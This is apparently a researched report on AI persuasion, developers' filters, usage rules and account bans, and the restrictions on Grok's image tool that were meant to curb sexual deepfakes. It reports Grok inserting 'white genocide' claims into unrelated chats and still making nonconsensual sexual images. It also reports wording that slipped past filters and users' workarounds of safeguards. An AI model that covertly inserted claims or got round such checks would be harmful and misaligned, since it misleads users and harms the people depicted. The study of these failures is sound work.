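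The researchers then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The demand for more material may explain both effects, since a model that has to produce 25 claims may run out of sound ones and start inventing others. The result therefore does not mean that falsehoods persuade people better than truths do. The distinction makes little difference to the user, because few people can check 25 claims in nine minutes.

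Hackenburg and colleagues also found that a small open-weight model can be made as persuasive as a leading company's model. They had Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on a personal computer, write at least 12 possible replies at every turn. A second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the reply most likely to change the person's mind. This raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home has no account that a developer could close, but the model that picked the replies in this study was a version of GPT-4o, which is not open-weight.

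### Talking people out of false beliefs

The same persuasiveness can correct misinformation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) report in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that, across nine trials, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how spread out people's answers are, and 0.45 is a large shift for one conversation about a belief people tend to hold firmly.

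Chatbots can also find corrections that a reader would miss. Mike Caulfield, who studies digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR that a chatbot found and summarised the only debunking of one conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish. Caulfield recommends asking the chatbot to re-examine the evidence after its first answer, because the second answer is usually better.

A rule that stopped chatbots from arguing about contested subjects would therefore block some corrections as well as propaganda. But these trials, like the political experiments, were limited to people who had agreed to talk to a chatbot. A committed believer at home may never ask one to challenge the belief.

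### Reaching people who have not agreed

Velez and colleagues tested whether a chatbot persuades people who don't have to discuss politics with it. They built a chatbot with web search and the other features of commercial products, and recruited registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first kept the normal chatbot. The second got a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever the subject came up naturally. The third used the normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

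Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. Converted into votes for or against a monthly payment of $1,500, those shifts are about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point shift is within the margin of error, which runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7.

Part of the problem was that basic income never came up in conversation for 40 per cent of the people with the persuasive chatbot. The researchers had chosen the topic because it fits easily into talk about jobs and money, and they paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third had discussed the topic, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page.

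But lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. If the effect fell entirely on the 60 per cent who encountered the subject, it averaged about 0.057 standard deviations among them (0.034 ÷ 0.6), only a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. A passing remark in an answer about household budgets is much weaker than a sustained argument. The models had a larger effect when the researchers paid people to discuss social media and secretly had the chatbot favour it. Opinion moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and more than half of that remained three weeks later.

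This is better evidence about everyday use than the survey experiments, but it concerns one policy that few voters think about. A 1-point effect could also decide a close referendum, if it is real and one company could produce it in everybody.

### Is writing the hard part?

Chatbots have made disinformation very cheap to write, but sceptics argue that writing was never the hard part. A propagandist has to write a false story only once, then find people who will see it, believe it and care. Most people pay little attention to politics, and those who seek out a false story often agree with it already. If demand and distribution limit the effect of disinformation, a thousandfold increase in text may change very little.

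Several findings support the sceptics. OpenAI saw no large-scale misuse of GPT-2, even in the forums where it expected to find some. The Pravda network published only 207 false claims across millions of articles, so it had plenty of material but too few readers. In the basic-income experiment, even a chatbot that people used every week seldom had an opportunity to persuade them. As Velez and colleagues point out, Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge the same limit on their own results, since it is unclear how many people would hold long political discussions with an AI outside a paid survey.

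The strongest reply is that chatbots also help misinformation spread, because a chatbot can repeat claims from a website that hardly anyone visits. According to the survey that BBC/EBU cite, about 7 per cent of people who follow news online used AI assistants for it in 2025, as did 15 per cent of those under 25. Those users trust the chatbot more than they would an unknown site. But the false story reaches only people who ask about it, and in the July 2026 test about three-quarters of the answers debunked it.

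Chatbots have made conversation cheap as well as writing, and the change in conversation is larger. A million nine-minute conversations would once have taken a campaign 150,000 hours of human work. A chatbot can hold them at little cost, and they persuade people better than a written message does. The campaign must still get a million people to start talking and keep talking, which the experiments did by paying participants.

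A company that runs a popular chatbot already has an audience for any misinformation it wants to spread. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed quickly because the remarks were out of place. A developer that inserted claims more subtly would be harder to catch, but the basic-income experiment suggests that it would also persuade far fewer people. Restricting who may use a chatbot offers no protection against this, because the developer sets the restrictions and is targeting the people it allows in.

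## How do filters, usage rules and account bans work, and what do they miss?

Most developers try to keep abuse off their services, and those who run a hosted chatbot have several chances to stop it. Suppose a man asks a chatbot for ten messages to his former girlfriend, each in the voice of a different stranger, telling her that she is disgusting and should leave town. The developer has different information about him at each stage of handling this request.

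### One request, stage by stage

He has already agreed to a usage policy, the part of the contract that says what users may not do. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) compared the policies of 30 developers and found 127 distinct prohibitions. Twenty-six policies explicitly banned harassment or abuse, and the same number explicitly banned misinformation or disinformation. The rules on sexual content differed more. Some developers banned it broadly, while Meta and Mistral banned only content related to prostitution or sexual violence.

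The man has therefore broken the rules of almost any chatbot he might use, but the policy does nothing to stop him. Klyman expects such policies to restrain companies, which fear lawsuits, but to have little effect on the average individual. They mainly give the developer grounds to act later. A long list of prohibitions doesn't mean strict enforcement. Developers of open-weight models banned an average of 24.5 uses, compared with 20 for developers of closed models, perhaps because a rule they cannot enforce puts little burden on them.

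An input filter may check his request next. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) distinguishes filters that check the request, for example for sensitive words, from filters that check the model's output. A word list is fast and inexpensive to run but doesn't account for context. It would flag "disgusting" in a message from a woman asking how to answer her harasser but miss a politely worded threat. When the paper was written, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 refused a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat.

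If the request gets through, the model itself may refuse. It can use the whole conversation, including an earlier remark that the woman has blocked his number. But it cannot check what he says about himself or his purpose.

An output filter then checks the reply before he sees it and can catch abuse that the wording of the request disguised. It works less well when each message is mild and the harm comes from sending ten of them to a frightened person. The developer also doesn't know whether he sends them, because he can copy the text into another app.

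The developer can also search its records afterwards. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching among its tools. Hash-matching compares a digital fingerprint of a file with those of known illegal images, so it can't detect newly written insults. Searching across conversations is more useful for these, since OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges that a message can seem harmless alone but worrying as part of a longer pattern.

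OpenAI also accepts reports from users, but a harasser will not report himself, and his victim cannot see his conversations with the chatbot. User reports are more likely to help when a chatbot mistreats its own user or posts in public, as Grok did on X.

Trained staff review the accounts and conversations that OpenAI's systems flag. They can read the surrounding conversation and look at the user's behaviour over time, so they can judge intent better than a filter can. But they have only the user's account of events, so they will not know, for example, that a court has ordered a man to stay away from a woman unless he mentions it.

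If the reviewers find a violation, OpenAI may warn him, limit his account or close it. It says it considers how severe the violation is and whether he has broken the rules before. Anthropic also warns users. For API customers, it ties warnings to thresholds of violations across the whole account, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. That makes sense because a company's API account may carry messages from thousands of its own customers, and a single abusive message is weak evidence about the company.

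The last stage, which few cases reach, is a report to the authorities. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. Suspected sexual material involving children goes to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, has run since 1998. A request for ten insulting messages to an adult would probably lead to neither. OpenAI says that most of its enforcement happens directly between the company and the user, so the woman would probably never learn of the request, even if he lost his account over it.

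### Why most of a good filter's alarms can be false

Harassment makes up a small share of what people type into chatbots, and this limits even an accurate filter. Take one million messages, of which 1,000 are harassing. The filter catches 95 per cent of the harassing messages and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. These numbers are invented, but they show the problem:

- Correct flags: 0.95 × 1,000 = 950
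- False flags: 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990
- Share of flags that are correct: 950 ÷ (950 + 9,990) ≈ 8.7 per cent

More than nine in ten flags are false because there are 999 harmless messages for every harassing one. On a forum where one message in ten was harassing, the same filter would make 95,000 correct flags and 9,000 false ones, so 91 per cent would be correct. An accuracy figure from a test set full of abuse can therefore be a poor guide to how a filter performs on ordinary conversations. Zeng and colleagues had this problem when they searched for users who mistreat chatbots, and most of the flagged messages were false alarms.

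A second check on the flagged messages can help a great deal if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. The table compares two cases in which the second check confirms 95 per cent of the correct flags. It also confirms 1 per cent of the false flags in the first case and half of them in the second case.

| | One filter | Second check with independent errors | Second check that repeats half the false alarms |
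|---|---|---|---|
| Harassing messages flagged | 950 | about 902 | about 902 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 9,990 | about 100 | 4,995 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 8.7% | 90% | 15% |
| Harassing messages missed | 50 | about 98 | about 98 |

Two classifiers trained on similar text will probably misclassify the same jokes, song lyrics and quotations, so their results will be closer to the last column. A person who reads the surrounding conversation has information that the first filter lacked, but reviewing all 10,940 flags at a minute each would take 182 hours. Those flags come from one million messages, and a service may handle many times more in a day. Whether a classifier or a person does the second check, it also discards some correct flags, so the number of missed messages nearly doubles.

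Developers can also count flags per account. If a filter wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless messages, a harmless user who sends 100 messages has a 63 per cent chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), so a one-flag rule would ban most such users. The chance of five or more flags is only about 0.3 per cent. A user who sends ten harassing messages among the hundred will almost certainly get at least five flags.

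A threshold like this works well against persistent abusers but misses anyone who sends one terrible message and stops. In practice, false alarms also cluster among certain users, so the threshold can catch people who have done nothing wrong. A crime novelist or a hate speech researcher, for example, may set off the filter every day.

### How often do models refuse?

Independent tests in 2026 found large differences between models. For example, the companion tests by Liao and colleagues found that some chatbots mistreat their own users much more than others. Models also do not reliably refuse to write disinformation aimed at other people. Two voice chatbots produced about half of the false scripts that Blachez and colleagues requested. No single refusal rate therefore describes "current models", and a model that does well on one kind of harm may not do well on another.

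Developers may also put less work into preventing kinds of abuse that few companies prohibit. Klyman argues that they have less reason to train models to refuse these uses, and less data to build filters with. This should be less of a problem for harassment, since nearly every policy bans it.

Some abuse involves requests that look harmless on their own, so a model has little reason to refuse them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network with users in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, among other places, that had ChatGPT write comments about the arrest in Argentina of Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader. Many of the comments defended Rudnev or criticised the courts, as any citizen may do. They were deceptive because the network used fake accounts to post them, with instructions for each account to post 20 times a day. A model asked for one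 such comment could not detect the deception without information about the fake accounts.

Determined users also sometimes get around refusals and filters. Klyman cites research that found such weaknesses, and concludes that even companies that keep their models on their own servers probably cannot enforce their policies in many cases. An imperfect safeguard can still deter people who act on impulse.

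*Grok'd*, by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a British research group, examined 1,625 requests for Grok to alter pictures of people, posted on X during one hour on 7 January 2026. Of these, 72 per cent concerned women, and 98 per cent of those were sexual. More than half of all the requests used similar or repeated wording, and dozens were nearly identical. CIR concluded that X could have blocked many of the requests based on their wording, without much effect on other uses of Grok's image tool.

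Such a block would at least match what abusers were typing, whereas OpenAI's early limit on GPT-3's output length was based on a guess and did little. The "more than half" figure is probably too high, though, because CIR found the requests through a keyword search, which favours requests that use the expected words. CIR also expects users to find new wording eventually. On 9 January, its analysts took only 15 minutes to find two workarounds that people were using to make sexual images of children.

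CIR adds that ChatGPT and Google's image generator Nano Banana, which have basic safeguards, had been far less visibly abused at scale. Abuse of Grok was easier to see because Grok published its pictures on X, while a picture made in a private ChatGPT conversation would not appear in anyone's count unless the user posted it.

### A few accounts, and millions of bans

Bans are most useful if a few people cause much of the harm, because they act on people rather than on individual requests, as filters do. CIR found signs of this with Grok, reporting that prolific accounts made substantial proportions of the abusive requests. Of the 20 most active accounts it lists, six had joined X in 2025 and the rest earlier, so most of the heaviest users had not opened new accounts to make these requests. CIR found at least a rough location for 16 of the 20, including accounts that appeared to be in Britain,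 Spain and Canada.

This makes bans look promising, since an older account may have followers and a history that its owner would not want to lose. But CIR does not say what share of the requests the 20 accounts made, and an hour is a short time to identify habitual abusers. Some of the 20 may have been unusually active that morning, and heavier users elsewhere may have been asleep. The finding supports banning the most prolific accounts first, but it does not show how much abuse would remain after X had banned them.

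Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* shows bans on a much larger scale, with 11.4 million accounts banned in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million banned in the previous six months. The total is not broken down by reason, so it doesn't show how many accounts were banned for harassment. Anthropic also bans accounts for being opened from an unsupported country or breaking other terms of service. More sign-ups, more automated fake accounts or stricter detection could each have caused the increase.

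Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in the same six months, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11 per cent of the number appealed. In the second half of 2024, according to Anthropic's *Platform Security*, it reversed 1,500 bans after 36,000 appeals, or about 4 per cent. By its own later judgement, then, Anthropic wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts in early 2026. If the bans that users didn't appeal were wrong as often as those they did, the total would be about 1.2 million. The true figure is probably lower, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, but some innocent users will also have gone elsewhere instead of appealing.

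### What the child-abuse reports count

The figures for child sexual abuse material are more specific, and they show that enforcement is much easier when the developer knows exactly what to look for. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026. Hash-matching, which checks files against a list of digital fingerprints of known material, produced 12,614 of them, or 84 per cent. A classifier for images not previously catalogued produced 2,018, and 193 concerned other exploitation, such as grooming or an immediate risk to a child. A matched fingerprint leaves little room for argument about intent or context, but no such list exists for harassing messages.

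OpenAI sent far more reports in the same period, 126,597, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. Its users don't necessarily behave worse, since the number also depends on how many people use a service, what they can upload to it and how hard the company looks. The total isn't a count of offenders either, because OpenAI says it may file several reports about one user or one piece of content, and it includes supplements to earlier reports. A rising number could mean more abuse, better detection or more reports per case.

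### Bans on influence operations

OpenAI's threat reports describe individual cases in more detail. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who soon afterwards became prime minister. The plan included fake complaints from supposed foreign residents and accusations of far-right leanings. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help.

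The campaign achieved little. OpenAI found YouTube videos with single-digit view counts, and the most popular meme it could trace on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views. The user said social media platforms had taken down almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. Those removals may have hurt the campaign more than the refusal did.

The same user described a wide effort to harass Chinese dissidents, with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics. Operators claimed to have spread a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for Jie Lijian, an activist who was alive. They also said they had provoked another dissident, Hui Bo, into arguing with abusive replies, then sent X thousands of complaints about his answers. X had restricted Hui's account by November 2025, though OpenAI could not confirm why. The operation ran Chinese open-weight models on its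 own machines, where no developer could ban it, so losing a ChatGPT account only took away a tool it used for editing.

OpenAI's later cases support the same conclusion. In October 2026 it announced bans on a Russian operation in Latin America and an Iranian one that had placed almost 100 articles under false names. The Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They ran a supposed research centre whose local employees did not know they were working for Russians. Those employees seem to have written much of what it published themselves, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). Banning the operators' accounts would therefore not have shut the centre down.

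OpenAI rated the Russian operation in Category 5 on the Breakout Scale, which measures an influence operation's reach from 1 to 6. OpenAI had never disrupted an operation rated that high, yet this one made relatively little of its material with ChatGPT.

A smaller example supports the sceptics who say that distribution matters more than writing. A user connected to Rybar, a pro-Russian network, had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X. One, posted by an account with over 600,000 followers, got more than 150,000 views, while another, posted by an account with 827 followers, got 57. X could have cut the readership far more by removing the larger account than OpenAI could by preventing one post.

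These bans may be most useful for what OpenAI learns before it imposes them. The Chinese user's requests revealed tactics, targets and a website, which OpenAI could then publish. Companies can also share leads. A tip from Meta led OpenAI to act against a ChatGPT user who was writing articles against Ukraine and the West for African news sites. Meta removed the Facebook pages that carried some of the user's work. By then, several of the articles had appeared on mainstream news sites under the name of a Dr Manuel Godsin, who seems not to exist.

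### Do banned users come back?

Some banned users return with a new account. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user whose conversations had broken its rules on violence. Its reviewers considered telling the police but saw no credible and imminent plan. OpenAI says the user evaded the ban with a second account. On 10 February 2026 she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

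O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, told the Canadian government in a letter that the killer had used a second account. OpenAI had a system for detecting people who return after a ban, but discovered this account only after the police released her name. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for contacting the police and would report the first account if it discovered that account today. Nobody can say whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the killings, but the case shows that a ban without a report can leave a dangerous person still using the chatbot without the developer's knowledge.

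Organised groups also return after bans. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes "recidivism" by a probable Russian influence operation, which used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video generators. Many of the accounts OpenAI bans belong to people who were never allowed to have one. OpenAI does not offer its services in Russia, and the operators in the October 2026 case got in through VPNs, which hide a user's location. The Chinese users in OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) also used VPNs. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (2026) reports that the Russians who promoted a dubious think tank that summer did too.

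How often banned users return is unknown. Published totals count accounts, so one person banned five times is counted five times. Some of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans may be the same people or automated programs signing up again. OpenAI says it also closes a banned user's other accounts and tries to detect new ones, but it can count only the returns it notices, and it missed the Tumbler Ridge account. Returning is harder if an account requires a payment card, as CIR points out, though some services accept cryptocurrency. Returning is easiest where a free account needs only a new email address.

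### Can outsiders check?

Outsiders can check parts of individual cases. When OpenAI names a hashtag, a website or a false author, anyone can look for it. Reporters can also question the people involved. Researchers linked to the Russian-promoted think tank told the press that it had falsely claimed them as members. In 2023, the Chinese service of Voice of America, the US-funded broadcaster, reported false claims of Jie's death, long before OpenAI read about them in a user's prompts. But only OpenAI has the prompts, and it often warns that its evidence is limited to what the operators chose to type. Propagandists also have good reason to exaggerate when they write to their superiors.

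Claims about enforcement as a whole are much harder to test. Klyman found that of 14 developers that had supplied transparency reports by 2024, 10 gave some broad details of enforcement and only eight disclosed whether users could appeal. Google said it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. At that time, neither the European Union's AI Act nor the voluntary commitments American companies had made to the White House required developers to enforce their usage policies. A company could therefore publish strict rules for the sake of its reputation and never enforce them.

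The European Union's Digital Services Act has made developers publish more data by requiring online services to report how they moderate content, but the figures are hard to interpret. In its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, OpenAI explains that it counts warnings as "suspensions", so the suspension figure overstates how many people it locked out. It also counts removing an item and closing the account behind it as two actions. The company cautions that the data may not be comparable between services or between years.

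Outsiders can test the reporting system. In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate opened a ChatGPT account posing as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, held conversations about self-harm and eating disorders, and reported harmful replies through OpenAI's form. The Center published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The test used one account on one day and did not cover harassment, and the Center campaigns for stricter regulation. Still, the test directly checked a service that OpenAI says it provides, and other researchers could repeat it.

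No such test exists for how much harassment gets through, which is what matters most to victims. Independent researchers would need a random sample of conversations, including those that no filter flagged, to estimate how many harassing requests the developer caught and how many it missed. Developers have good privacy reasons not to share such a sample, but without one, the total number of bans or reports shows only how much enforcement took place, not how much abuse remains.

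## Did restricting Grok's image tool reduce sexual deepfakes?

In January 2026 X restricted Grok's image tool twice within a week, first with a paywall and then with safeguards against undressing real people. Sexualised pictures became a much smaller share of what Grok posted on X, and their number almost certainly fell too. But people were still getting sexual deepfakes from Grok on X in late March. Nobody has published a count for Grok's own website and app, so it is unclear whether the restrictions reduced the total or moved much of the abuse somewhere less visible.

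### A paywall, then safeguards

On 9 January X limited image requests to the @Grok account to paying subscribers. By 15 January it had announced technical measures to stop the account from editing real people into revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European non-profit, sets out the order of events:

| Date in January 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
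| 2 | French authorities open an investigation |
| 3 | Elon Musk warns users against making illegal content with Grok |
| 8 | The European Commission orders X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year |
| 9 | X puts the @Grok account's image tool behind a paywall |
| 12 | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opens an investigation |
| 13–14 | AI Forensics takes a second sample of Grok's images |
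| 15 | X says it has put safeguards in place |

Grok's account posted an apology on 28 December for sexualised images of two young girls. The chatbot's apology did not commit its owner to anything, and the paywall came 12 days later.

The paywall covered only requests to the public account, which left other routes open:

- People who did not pay could still alter pictures with X's edit button.
- Grok's own website and app still made sexual images. In August 2025 xAI had added a "Spicy Mode" to the website that allowed full nudity, and two days before the paywall WIRED and AI Forensics reported that users were making far more explicit material there than on X.
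- Anyone willing to pay could carry on as before until the safeguards took effect.

The @Grok account published its pictures automatically, but people who used Grok's website had to post the results themselves. For people who didn't pay, X had therefore restored one of the steps that Grok had removed from making and spreading a deepfake. That probably deterred casual users most.

### From 53 per cent to under 10

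The figures from before the paywall come from *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), also published by AI Forensics. Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that the @Grok account had posted between 25 December and 1 January at the request of about 8,500 users. Google's Gemini model classified 53 per cent of the images as showing a person in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini. Of the people in minimal attire, 81 per cent appeared to be women. A manual check of 100 images gave similar results.

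When AI Forensics sampled Grok's images again on 13 and 14 January, the share showing people in minimal attire had fallen from more than half to below 10 per cent. Its brief does not give the size of this sample, but the fall is too large to be chance unless the sample was tiny.

Minimal attire is a rough measure of abuse, as it was in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's count, because Gemini was given only the finished picture. In one case Bouchaud describes, a teenager posted a picture of herself with a harmless request to Grok, and other users replied with sexual requests about her. Clothing alone does not show whether the person pictured wanted the image or a stranger requested it. Some of the pictures in both the 53 per cent and the later 10 per cent were therefore harmless.

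### What the paywall could have done alone

Verified accounts, most of which pay X for a subscription, made 22 per cent of Grok's images before 9 January and virtually all of them afterwards. If verified accounts carried on as before, everyone else stopped, and both groups had been asking for the same kinds of picture, Grok would now post 220 images for every 1,000 it used to post, and 53 per cent of those would still show someone in minimal attire.

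| | Images | In minimal attire | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the paywall | 1,000 | 530 | 53% |
| Paywall alone | 220 | about 117 | 53% |
| Paywall, with the share AI Forensics later found | 220 | under 22 | under 10% |

On these assumptions, the paywall alone would have cut the number of such pictures by 78 per cent and left their share unchanged. The share fell, so something else probably changed too. If both effects were as large as the table assumes, the number fell by about 96 per cent. This is only an estimate, because AI Forensics did not count all the images Grok posted after 9 January. Some abusers will have bought a subscription to carry on, and some subscribers may have lost interest.

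The paywall could explain the whole fall only if subscribers had behaved very differently from other users all along. If just 10 per cent of subscribers' images had shown minimal attire in December, about 65 per cent of other users' images (508 of 780) would have to have done so. This is possible but unlikely. Splitting the December images by type of account would settle it, but AI Forensics has not published that breakdown.

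AI Forensics attributes the fall to safeguards. X announced them only as the second sample was ending, so if this is right, X must have switched some of them on earlier, as companies often do. But Musk had also threatened users with consequences, regulators in several countries had taken an interest, and the craze that his bikini picture encouraged on 31 December may have been fading on its own. AI Forensics had no comparison group that kept the old tool, so its figures cannot separate the effect of the safeguards from these other possible causes.

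### Two million conversations, after the restrictions

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), a study from Delft University of Technology, examined what got through once both measures were in place. The team first asked X for data under the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets researchers request public data to study the risks of large platforms. X refused, so the team used ten accounts to visit Grok's public replies page at random times each day and record the latest conversations. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026 they gathered 2,039,067 conversations, and Grok had made an image in 51,477 of them.

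The team could still retrieve the pictures for 50,041 of these. They used Qwen3.5, an open-weight AI model, to look for conversations in which a user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok produced one. The model flagged 2,643. One researcher read every flagged conversation and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 per cent of the 50,041. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Excluding those leaves 1,469, or 2.94 per cent.

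Both figures could be somewhat low. Pictures had disappeared from 1,436 conversations, and users or moderators may have deleted some of them. Abusive pictures are the most likely to be deleted. Qwen3.5 also missed some cases. Three researchers checked 100 flagged and 100 unflagged conversations and found that the model had caught about 98 per cent of the true cases, which implies one miss among the 100 unflagged. If 1 per cent of all 47,398 unflagged conversations were also misses, there would be about 470 more deepfakes and the share would rise to 4 per cent, but an estimate based on a single miss is very unreliable.

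Confirmed cases of abuse appeared throughout the five weeks, usually in a low single-digit percentage of each day's image conversations, with one peak slightly above 6 per cent. The 1,526 cases in the sample average about 41 a day. The daily number on X was higher, but nobody outside the company knows what fraction of Grok's conversations the researchers collected.

Making images had become a much smaller part of how people used the account. Bouchaud found that at least a quarter of the posts mentioning @Grok in late December asked for an image, whereas only 2.5 per cent of the Delft conversations contained an image Grok had made. The first figure counts requests and the second counts finished images, so they are not equivalent, but a tenfold gap is still good evidence that Grok's public output of images fell, and the number of sexual deepfakes with it.

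### Bunny suits instead of bikinis

In early January people were typing "put her in a bikini", but only 5.2 per cent of the confirmed cases in the Delft sample involved replacing someone's clothes with swimwear. Far more asked for more revealing clothing (60.4 per cent), a sexualised outfit such as a bunny suit or latex (54.1 per cent), or the removal of clothes (42.2 per cent). These percentages overlap because three-quarters of the conversations included several of these requests.

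Other requests did not mention nudity. Users asked Grok to add wetness or a second person (25.5 per cent), alter the pose or camera angle (20.2 per cent), make the fabric sheer or shiny (14.7 per cent), enlarge parts of the body (10.3 per cent), shorten or cut open a garment (9.9 per cent), or change the face (5.1 per cent). In 28.4 per cent of cases they asked for a particular costume, usually by attaching a second picture for Grok to copy it from.

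X's safeguards may have pushed users away from asking for bikinis. The Centre for Information Resilience had predicted that users would find new wording. But there is no count of the same categories from before January, so the change could also be due to fashion. A filter that looks for words such as "bikini" or "naked" would miss many of these requests. "Make the dress red and transparent" could be an ordinary instruction for a drawing of a doll, and "use the outfit in the second picture" contains no sexual words. Fontana and colleagues recommend checking the request together with the original picture, any reference picture and the result before Grok posts anything.

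### Who was in the pictures, and who asked for them

Of the confirmed conversations, 85.9 per cent sexualised one person, and 80.9 per cent of the people in them appeared to be women. The best-known targets included American singers and actresses, Indian film stars and several heads of government. Musk was among those targeted most often.

The researchers' model classed 25.1 per cent of targets as content creators, 23.9 per cent as celebrities and 22.7 per cent as private individuals. These shares are unreliable, because the model gave the right role only 52 per cent of the time in a check, and people also found it hard to tell a private person from someone with a small online following. The researchers think the share of private individuals is more likely to be too low than too high. Private individuals may find the abuse harder to fight, since few of them have a publicist or lawyer watching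 for it.

The findings about users matter more for policy. Of nearly 20,000 people who asked Grok for an image, 839 made all 1,526 confirmed deepfakes. Among them, 170 made more than one, producing 857 in total, and the nine most active made 309, about a fifth of all the deepfakes. If X had banned each of the 170 after their first deepfake, and none had returned, it would have prevented 687 deepfakes, or 45 per cent.

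Those bans would not have removed the 669 people who appear only once in the data, and even a perfect system of bans acts only after the first victim. But the figures support the Centre for Information Resilience's observation that a few prolific accounts stood out in one hour of requests in January. The figures also come from a period when users had to pay to make these requests, so X presumably had payment details for most of the nine, which should make it harder for them to return unnoticed.

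### Why 53, 10 and 3 are not one series

It would be easy to line up the three percentages and conclude that the restrictions removed 94 per cent of Grok's sexual deepfakes. They measure different things:

| | Late December | 13–14 January | 19 February to 27 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 53% | Under 10% | About 3% |
| Source | Bouchaud | AI Forensics | Fontana and colleagues |
| Share of what | Images | Images | Conversations with an image |
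| What counted | Anyone in minimal attire | Anyone in minimal attire | A user's explicit request to sexualise a real person, which Grok fulfilled |
| Evidence on consent | None | None | Whether users said the picture showed them |
| Restrictions | None | Paywall, and perhaps safeguards | Paywall and safeguards |

AI Forensics' 53 per cent and the Delft figure of 3 per cent count different things. A picture of an invented woman on a beach would count only towards the AI Forensics figure, while the Delft figure could include a fully covered real woman in a latex catsuit, whom AI Forensics would not count. Because the Delft images are not a subset of those AI Forensics counted, nobody can calculate what the Delft share would have been in December. The estimate of 3 million sexualised images cannot be used for this either, because it also included swimwear regardless of consent.

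Only the first two figures can reasonably be compared, and they show a large fall in revealing pictures within two weeks. The third shows that about one image conversation in 33 still produced a sexual deepfake after that. Fontana and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the problem was growing or shrinking, because they have no data from before the restrictions.

### Later tests

Reuters also tested Grok after X announced its safeguards. Grok still produced sexualised images of people, even when the reporters told it that the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). This is a serious failure because a filter usually has no information about consent, and here the reporters supplied it. The News International doesn't give the number of attempts or refusals, so the test shows that the safeguards could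 fail but not how often they did.

In January, AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations on Grok's own website and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Some of it appeared to show minors, and the group reported this to the French authorities. The sample probably over-represents explicit use, but it shows that people could still generate sexual content on the website as of 20 January, despite the safeguards on X.

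In June, five months after the restrictions, dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still available on Grok.com, WIRED found. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports this finding and adds that guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating openly. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) likewise contrasts the images with the company's promises. The images may have been made before January, so they are better evidence of poor removal than of continued production, though the difference may not matter much to the women pictured.

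### Did X make money from abuse?

X has blamed users for illegal images and maintained that it has dealt with the fault in its tool. Musk said on 3 January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. xAI's terms also make users responsible for what Grok produces for them. X rejected the allegations against it and pointed to its new safeguards, according to the law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. Ofcom called the safeguards a "welcome development" but continued its investigation.

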